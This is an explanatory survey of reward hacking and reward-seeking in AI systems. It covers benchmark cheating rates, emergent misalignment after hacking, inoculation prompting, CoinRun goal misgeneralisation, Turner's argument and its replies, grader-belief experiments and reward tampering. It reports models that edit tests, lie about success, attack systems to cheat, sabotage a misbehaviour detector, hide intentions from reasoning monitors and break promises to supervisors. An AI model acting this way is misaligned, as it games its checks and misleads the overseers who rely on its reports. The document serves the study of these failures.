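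A model doesn't always learn to use a loophole. The research group EleutherAI assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and expected reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking fairly easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack only very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that these models tend not to apply a hack learned on one problem to others. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did this much more readily than the Qwen models. A model can't receive reward for a shortcut it never tries, so a slow start is weak evidence of how the model will behave after its first few successes.

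### Gaming a task when nobody gives a reward

Most published rates of reward hacking come from tests of finished models, whose parameters no longer change. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes reward hacking, which developers have to prevent during training, from the loopholes that evaluators have to worry about when they test a model. If a model doing a job for a customer edits the tests meant to check its work, it receives no reward for doing so. Strictly speaking, this is specification gaming, although the term used in most benchmarks is reward hacking.

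A model that edits tests to make them pass may have learned the habit in training, or it may have misunderstood the task. If a customer asks only for all the tests to pass, editing them satisfies the request as written. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding but might do little about a habit learned in training.

In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gives evidence against simple misunderstanding. It found that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. The models showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR also tried changing the prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results:

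| Instruction added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that METR made few attempts with each prompt. The differences between them may therefore be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

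The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an August 2026 analysis by the research lab Transluce, which searched real programming sessions for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the monitoring and review of their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

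### How often current models do it

Three tests from 2026 give comparable rates of reward hacking for several models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tools and realistic opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. It counted runs in which the models used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The security company Gray Swan published the newest results in December, from 25 scenarios in which agents could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rates, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models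 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* the highest.

| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (lowest) | 0% |
| Thaman, May 2026 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (highest) | 13.9% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
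| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 represents 67 of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. The 0.8% rate must come from well over a hundred runs, not one run of each of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, because a single hack in 25 runs would be 4%.

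OpenAI models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, and Anthropic's two came next. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had rates in double figures. This wide spread on the same scenarios suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Gray Swan argues that the target should be "very close to 0%", because agents encounter such opportunities many times a day. An agent that met 20 independent opportunities a day would cheat at least once on about 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%, and on about 57% of days at 4.1%.

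Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on how easy the loophole is to find and how hard the honest solution is, so the gap between METR's 80% in 2025 and Gray Swan's 0.8% doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone. Rogero cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on one set of programming tasks. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated on its main software tasks, and declined to treat the results as a robust measure of the model's abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a real improvement on that model, but METR and Gray Swan used different tests. Running the newest models on METR's older tasks would give a much better comparison.

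Cheating can also make a model's other scores misleading. The software company Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a widely used programming benchmark. According to Rogero, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. An ordinary success rate would include both kinds of solution without distinguishing them.

Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models links reinforcement learning to higher rates of hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, but R1-Zero received much more intensive reinforcement learning and had the highest hacking rate of the 13 models. R1-Zero also skipped the instruction training that V3 received, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

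It's less clear whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero lists two studies in which they generally did, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other, and a third in which they hacked less. Greater capability could plausibly raise or lower the rate of hacking, since it makes both loopholes and honest solutions easier to find. Thaman found that models that didn't hack on standard tasks could start doing so on harder versions. A rate of 0% on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it gets stuck on another.

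In 72% of the hacking episodes that Thaman recorded, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Monitoring that reasoning can therefore catch many hacks. But Rogero cites work from OpenAI showing that if developers add the monitor's verdict to the reward, models can learn to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning and continue hacking. The monitor's verdict is another proxy, so models trained on it can learn to exploit it, as they can with the original reward.

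### Gridworlds and other loopholes built on purpose

Tests of finished models can't show how training changed them, so Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on text versions of the AI safety gridworlds. The models' results before training show why a gap between visible and hidden reward needs careful interpretation.

In one grid, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden area. The visible reward deducts points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. GPT-5-mini had a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, and the other three models had similar gaps between the two. But all four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the long route when supervised. The prompt hadn't told the models about the penalty, so they may have just been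 heading for the goal.

A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a grid that tests whether an agent accepts being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that triggers the shutdown for an object to collect. It moved straight onto the tile and, when the run ended, concluded that it had collected the object.

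Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The visible reward rose reliably, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to poor exploration, saying the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled into it before discovering a safer one. The pattern persisted when they assigned credit to individual actions more precisely, prompted the models to explore, or changed a bonus for randomness.

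That explanation fits the boat race, where laps earn as much as the two-cell loop, so a model that found laps first would gain no reward by switching to the loop. It fits the supervisor grid less well. The forbidden route earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is absent, so even an agent that had explored everything would take it then.

Researchers build loopholes on purpose so that they know what counts as a hack. They can then repeat the training with one thing changed, and see when the hack first appears and whether a remedy prevents it. But an experiment in which every environment has a loophole can't show how many ordinary environments have one. That requires an audit, such as Anthropic's review in April 2026. A planted loophole may also be easier to find than an accidental one, or easier to recognise as a test. Even planted loopholes can go largely unused, as the slow learning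 that EleutherAI saw in Qwen 3 shows, so results from one family of models may not hold for another.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Several experiments suggest that learning to cheat, for example on programming tests, can change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

The best-known study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in programming environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to share its developers' values, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports. Nobody had trained or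 instructed it to deceive, but when the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

The timing suggests that the hacking caused the misbehaviour. The study scored the model on six kinds of misbehaviour throughout training, and all six scores rose once it was hacking successfully in more than 2% of episodes. The scores didn't rise in a control run that used the same programming environments but penalised hacking. The hints came from documents written for the purpose or, in another version, from the prompt. Training on the documents alone did not increase the misbehaviour. With the hints, the model found the hacks sooner than it might have unaided, so the study doesn't show how quickly an ordinary training run would reach that point.

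Anthropic then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of making a chatbot helpful and harmless. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

Hacking can also spread from minor tasks to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of hacking that would cause little harm, then testing them on tasks where hacking would cause serious harm. The rate of successful hacking on the serious tasks rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was stronger in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking transfer. The models also learned by imitating examples, without receiving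 rewards. Anthropic had reported a related effect in 2024, when models trained in simpler settings went on to interfere with their own reward system.

In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment that used accidental loopholes instead of planted ones. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that models had hacked during at least one training run, or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, it attacked computer systems belonging to Anthropic and to other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

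Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity scenarios on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much, which is good evidence that the training caused the difference. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk, though the model might have behaved differently if the consequences had been real. Loopholes were also far more common in the experiment than in ordinary training. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas the April review had flagged a little over a tenth of production environments.

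Anthropic suspects that loopholes it had failed to remove contributed to incidents involving its own models in 2026, though it doesn't consider reward hacking the only cause. It also found that training environments designed to teach good behaviour could substantially reduce hacking. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

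### Training with permission to hack

Since nobody can find every loophole, MacDiarmid and colleagues also looked for a way to limit the damage when a model learns to hack. In a method called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The Decoder reports that other misbehaviour then fell sharply. Instructions that strictly warned against hacking produced the most misbehaviour.

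The proposed explanation is that reinforcing a hack also teaches the model something about itself, which depends on whether its instructions allowed hacking. If they forbade it, the update makes disobedience more likely as well as hacking, whereas if they permitted it, the hack is compatible with following instructions. The trained models behave very differently in other situations even when the tests, hacks and rewards are identical, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

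Anthropic had published a related result a month earlier. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that explicitly asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. In the November study, the model still learned to hack, and the permission mainly prevented the hacking from spreading to other behaviour. The earlier study trained its model on finished examples, while the November study used reinforcement learning.

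According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting in its own training. Rogero notes that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works, and that later work has found gaps in its protection. The technique also doesn't fix the faulty test, so developers still have to find and close the loophole. A model that has permission to copy the answers for 2, 7, 9 and 15 still gets full reward for a function that is wrong about 11.

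## Whether trained agents pursue the reward itself

Anthropic's finding about permitted hacks suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. If so, a trained agent may not aim at reward at all.

Discussions of this question often conflate three claims. The first is that an optimal policy maximises expected return, which is true by definition. The second is that training makes actions that earned reward more likely, which is a fact about the learning algorithm. The third, which is disputed, is that a trained agent chooses its actions because it believes they lead to high reward. This behaviour is called reward-seeking. Whether an agent is reward-seeking depends on what happens inside it, so the third claim could be true of one agent and false of another.

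The cleaning robot shows why the claims about optimality and training don't imply that trained agents seek reward. Under reward B, which is given for time in a clean room, the best policy is to clean up and then rest. One robot could store that policy as a two-line table. Another could contain a model of the room and of the program that computes its reward, and work out at every step which action will get the most reward. The two robots behave identically and get the same reward, so training on reward alone doesn't favour either. But if both learn that the program now rewards spills, and nobody trains them further, the robot with the table will keep resting and the other will start making spills.

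### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also fail to pursue what its reward measures. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

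The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that, so the reward was correct throughout. But in training, getting the coin and going right had required the same actions, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, where the agent does get a high reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did by going round in circles. The CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin.

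An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can mislead. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The agent had a second network, called a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, and didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the policy followed neither the intended goal nor the critic's estimate of reward.

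Sometimes an agent learns to pursue something that was only a means to reward during training. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

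Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which features of the training to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

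### Turner's argument

The CoinRun agent had no concept of reward, but a more capable agent might understand exactly how its training works. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that such an agent probably wouldn't pursue reward, although many researchers expected it to. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, which include PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agent.

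Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent decisions more likely in similar situations. The robot's network was presumably processing rubbish and bins when it made those decisions, so the update strengthens the parts that recognise rubbish and move it. The update doesn't by itself cause the network to represent the button. If the walls happened to be blue, reward would coincide with blue walls too, but nobody would expect the robot to seek out blue walls as a result.

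Later the robot may become capable enough to understand what the button does. Turner questions whether it would then press the button itself. By this stage its decisions serve the aim of putting rubbish away, and it can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and that it would then stop dealing with rubbish. Its existing aim therefore gives it a reason to leave the button alone. People who avoid an addictive drug because they foresee what it would do to them reason in much the same way.

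Turner responds to the objection that training selects agents for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward in training, such as finishing the task. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who want food, friends and love. The theorems that learning converges on an optimal policy, which are the basis of another objection, hold only if the agent tries every action in every state again and again. A real agent would soon destroy itself that way, so it may never find out how rewarding the button is.

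Turner expected capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. Still, Turner advised designers to stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise, because they would not get an agent that maximises it. They should instead ask what habits of thought each reward will build.

The argument depends heavily on the robot acquiring other aims before it understands reward. But language models are trained on text about graders, rewards and reinforcement learning before they receive any reward. A thought such as "the tests probably check only these four numbers" can therefore occur in the first week of reinforcement learning, and the update will strengthen it if the attempt succeeds. Turner said in 2022 that the essay had not analysed pretrained language models, and has since withdrawn the part of the argument that relied on this order.

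### Replies to Turner

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a policy of choosing whatever seems likely to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. If 3 of every 100 programming tasks have a faulty test that accepts only a wrong answer, a model that tries to write correct programs can earn reward on at most 97, while one that works out what each test accepts can earn it on all 100. Training would consistently favour the second model by this small margin unless the reward matched the task perfectly.

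Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that other features of training, such as a penalty that favours simpler networks, can outweigh a small difference in reward. An agent that already cares about the task might also avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Byrnes would have softened the essay's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. That version is much easier to defend, and it leaves the question to be settled case by case.

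Agents that plan are a harder case for Turner. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward, but doubts that any real training process leads towards it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, is more contentious. It searches through possible continuations and uses a network to estimate the value of positions it can't follow to the end of the game. For Turner, this means the program pursues what the network has learned to value, which might not be winning. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that a deeper search reaches more finished games, whose results are set by the rules, and so corrects the network's mistakes. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* takes up this objection. Such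 programs will give up pieces when they are ahead if that makes the win more certain, because a larger margin brings no extra reward.

How far such a program aims at reward therefore depends on how much of each decision comes from the search rather than from learned estimates, which developers can partly control. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that the people who design these algorithms want high reward, whatever the trained system pursues. They have a reason to build in a planner that predicts reward if doing so gets better results.

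Language models have since cheated on many tests, and some readers thought this refuted the essay. Turner disagrees, because "reward hacking" can mean either passing a test in an unintended way or pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and the essay was about the second. A model that copies the expected answers for 2, 7, 9 and 15 has passed in an unintended way, but it may be acting on a habit that training reinforced and need not value the reward signal. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

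This is a fair reading of the original essay, though it leaves the claim hard to test with the evidence developers normally collect. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce a model that both gives up the task for the reward signal in more than 70% of cases and tries to influence the signal itself.

### The behavioural selection model

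Whether reward-seeking emerges may depend on how it compares with other motives that would earn as much. The safety organisation Redwood Research developed the behavioural selection model to make that comparison. The model starts from the patterns of thought that affect an AI's behaviour once it is in use, and asks which motives would lead the AI to act in ways that get those patterns selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three main families:

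| Family | What the AI wants | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Scoring well is what it wants |
| Schemers | Something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power | Scoring well now helps it later |
| Kludges | Many separate things, such as tidy code and polite replies | Together, these motives happen to produce high-scoring behaviour |

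Ideal members of every family behave almost identically during training, so the amount of reward can't determine which one emerges. Something else must, such as training's tendency to favour simple patterns. Reward-seeking is simple in that a single aim applies to every task. A schemer also has a single aim, but it needs extra reasoning about why scoring well serves that aim and when to stop. If training never exercises that reasoning, it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

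Redwood Research argues that reward has no special status among the things a fitness-seeker might want. An AI might care about the reward for the whole episode, or only about the return that follows its current action. For a language model that gets one score at the end, with a discount factor of 1, the two are equal, so training can't separate them. Another AI might want to be the version that the developers deploy, even if that means getting less reward.

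The differences between these motives matter because some are easier to detect than others. Suppose developers honestly offer an AI control of its own training in a sealed environment. An AI that wants only reward should accept, if it believes them, and set its reward to the maximum, while an AI that wants to be deployed should refuse because accepting would expose it. Developers who respond to each warning sign with more training could therefore end up with an AI whose motives they can no longer detect. This argument relies on idealised cases. Redwood Research expects real motives to be mixed and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

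### A toy model of more varied training

*Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into mathematics. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, s their average reward, and l the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then ps + (1 − p)l, and following its gradient changes the log-odds of p, which is log(p/(1 − p)), at a rate proportional to

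p(1 − p)(s − l)

If reasoning about reward works better, p rises, but very slowly at first if it starts at 1%. The other 99% of attempts exercise the task-specific skills, so l improves quickly and may catch up with s. Once it does, p stops rising. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster than the alternative.

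When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one carries over to others. Suppose each additional environment speeds up the learning of reward-seeking by 10% of its original rate, because "work out what the grader rewards" is useful everywhere, but speeds up the learning of task-specific skills by only 1%. With 101 environments, the model learns reward-seeking 11 times as fast as in one environment, and task-specific skills only twice as fast. Adding environments can therefore let reward-seeking prevail from a lower initial p. In the toy model, the number of environments required rises as the initial p falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

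The result holds only if reasoning about reward scores higher on average and transfers at least as well as the direct skills. The model also assumes that every attempt fits into one category, that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and that improving at the task doesn't help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. A commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for the extra reasoning, which might not be worthwhile once an agent has learned the task well. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models.

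The toy model suggests that the remedy for CoinRun may not carry over. Moving the coin during training exposed an agent that was only running right, but it would not expose an agent that pursued reward. As long as the reward came from the coin, that agent would go to the coin wherever it was placed.

### Giving models opposite beliefs about the grader

If researchers can't tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model seeks reward, they have to create a situation in which reward-seeking would change the model's behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing what models believed about their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what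 the grader rewards.

Reading the model's written reasoning is an easier method, but it misses cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Another method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may suspect a test. One model decided to follow the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

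The researchers instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if a certain claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example of the behaviour to copy. Most of the claims concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.

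If a model writes more comprehensions after being taught that the grader likes them, that would not be enough to show that it is pursuing the grader's approval, because it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

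They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and about zero if it follows neither. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as other opponents. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, and the total lengths were closely matched.

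To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please users, the grader and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is also a reason to be cautious about small gaps.

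### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour against every opponent grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority. The grader's advantage grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results on the other two were mixed.

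Another experiment concerned honesty instead of programming style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor that it wouldn't use the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
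| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty had almost no effect when the grader rewarded finishing the task. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model recalled the leadership's view, reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail, and broke its promise. A similar pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

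The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it under those conditions would have seen it keep its promises 91% of the time and might have preferred it.

Redwood Research supplied two more models, which it had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hack-trained version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models also changed how they wrote lists. Learning to hack seems to have made both models more responsive to the grader in general, though the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

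The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better or reason for longer, although the researchers examined these explanations and found that none accounted for the results. Most settings used one trained copy of the model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model was not seeking reward or that it had failed to recall what it had read.

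The study is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves language models with only habits, but it doesn't settle Turner's narrower claim. A model that broke its promise also finished the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the signal. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid being changed.

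### Reward tampering

An agent that valued the reward signal for its own sake might have a reason to interfere with the process that produces it. Everitt and Hutter (2018) include this problem, often called wireheading, in a catalogue of ways reinforcement learning agents can become misaligned, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Unlike the other failures, wireheading could occur even if the reward formula described the designer's wishes perfectly.

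The cleaning robot shows when tampering would yield more reward than doing the task. Under reward B, with γ = 0.9, cleaning up and resting is worth 9. Suppose the robot could instead spend its first step trying to take control of the signal. With probability q it succeeds and receives M on every later step, and otherwise it receives nothing. The attempt is worth 9qM. If the signal can go as high as M = 100, the attempt is worth more than cleaning whenever q is above 1%. If the signal can't exceed 1, the normal reward for a clean room, the attempt can at best equal cleaning. But this limit helps less when the task is hard. If cleaning were worth only 3, the attempt would be worth more whenever q was above one in three, even with the limit.

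This calculation assumes that the robot ranks its plans by the number it will receive. In later work, Everitt and colleagues separated tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it uses. An agent that judges possible futures by its *current* reward function gains nothing from replacing that function, because the replacement's high scores don't count under the current one. It might still gain from feeding the current function false information. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot is safer in both respects because its goal concerns the rubbish rather than any number.

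Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward. In normal operation, "reward depends on the state of the room" and "reward depends on the number that arrives" fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that plans for long-term reward therefore has a reason to find out which is true and, if reward depends on the number, to secure it. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. It also depends on the assumptions that testing the explanations requires little sacrifice and that the agent has some way of succeeding against people who try to stop it.

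Current language models don't clearly meet these conditions. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models that had learned simpler forms of cheating altered their own reward in well under 1% of trials. The model that Anthropic later trained entirely on hackable environments would tamper with its reward, though only in simulated scenarios.

The length of time the agent cares about also matters. Redwood Research notes that an AI rewarded after a short task has little time to gain lasting control over anything before its reward arrives. An AI that treats its whole deployment as a single episode would have far more opportunity.

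## Specifying intentions with more than a fixed reward

A fixed reward gives zero weight to anything the designer left out, such as the vase on the cleaning robot's floor. Designers can instead have the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what they wanted, or learn its reward from people's choices. They can also add limits that the agent must respect, or have a language model grade the agent's work against written standards.

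### The written reward as evidence

People usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot later drives straight through some.

In inverse reward design, the robot infers what the designer probably wanted from the reward she wrote and the environment she wrote it for. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

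P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w\* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w\* contains the true weights on features such as grass and lava, w̃ contains the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ is the training environment. A robot following the written reward in that environment produces a trajectory ξ, and φ(ξ) counts the features along it. The expectation is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each possible true reward.

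Suppose the designer can write either a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it. The robot thinks it equally likely that lava is harmless and that crossing it reduces the return by 10. If the training map has a shortcut across lava, the shortcut is worth 10 if lava is harmless and 0 if it isn't, while the detour is worth 8 either way. With β = 0.5, a designer who knows lava is harmless writes the reward that ignores it with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or about 73%. A designer who knows it is harmful does so with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁴), or about 1.8%. Seeing the reward that ignores lava therefore lowers the robot's probability that lava is harmful from 50% to about 2%.

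If the training map has no lava, both rewards produce the same behaviour. The designer is then equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of lava, so the probability stays at 50%. The same written reward would be strong evidence of what she thinks of lava if the map had contained some.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward can still be careless if it maximises the average of the possible rewards, because it then acts as if that average were certain. If it gave lava only a 10% chance of being harmful, it would value the shortcut at 9 and take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the plan that does best in the worst case.

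"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when no feature identified lava and the robots had only 50 raw measurements of each cell. All the methods did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier trained on the familiar kinds of terrain, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target.

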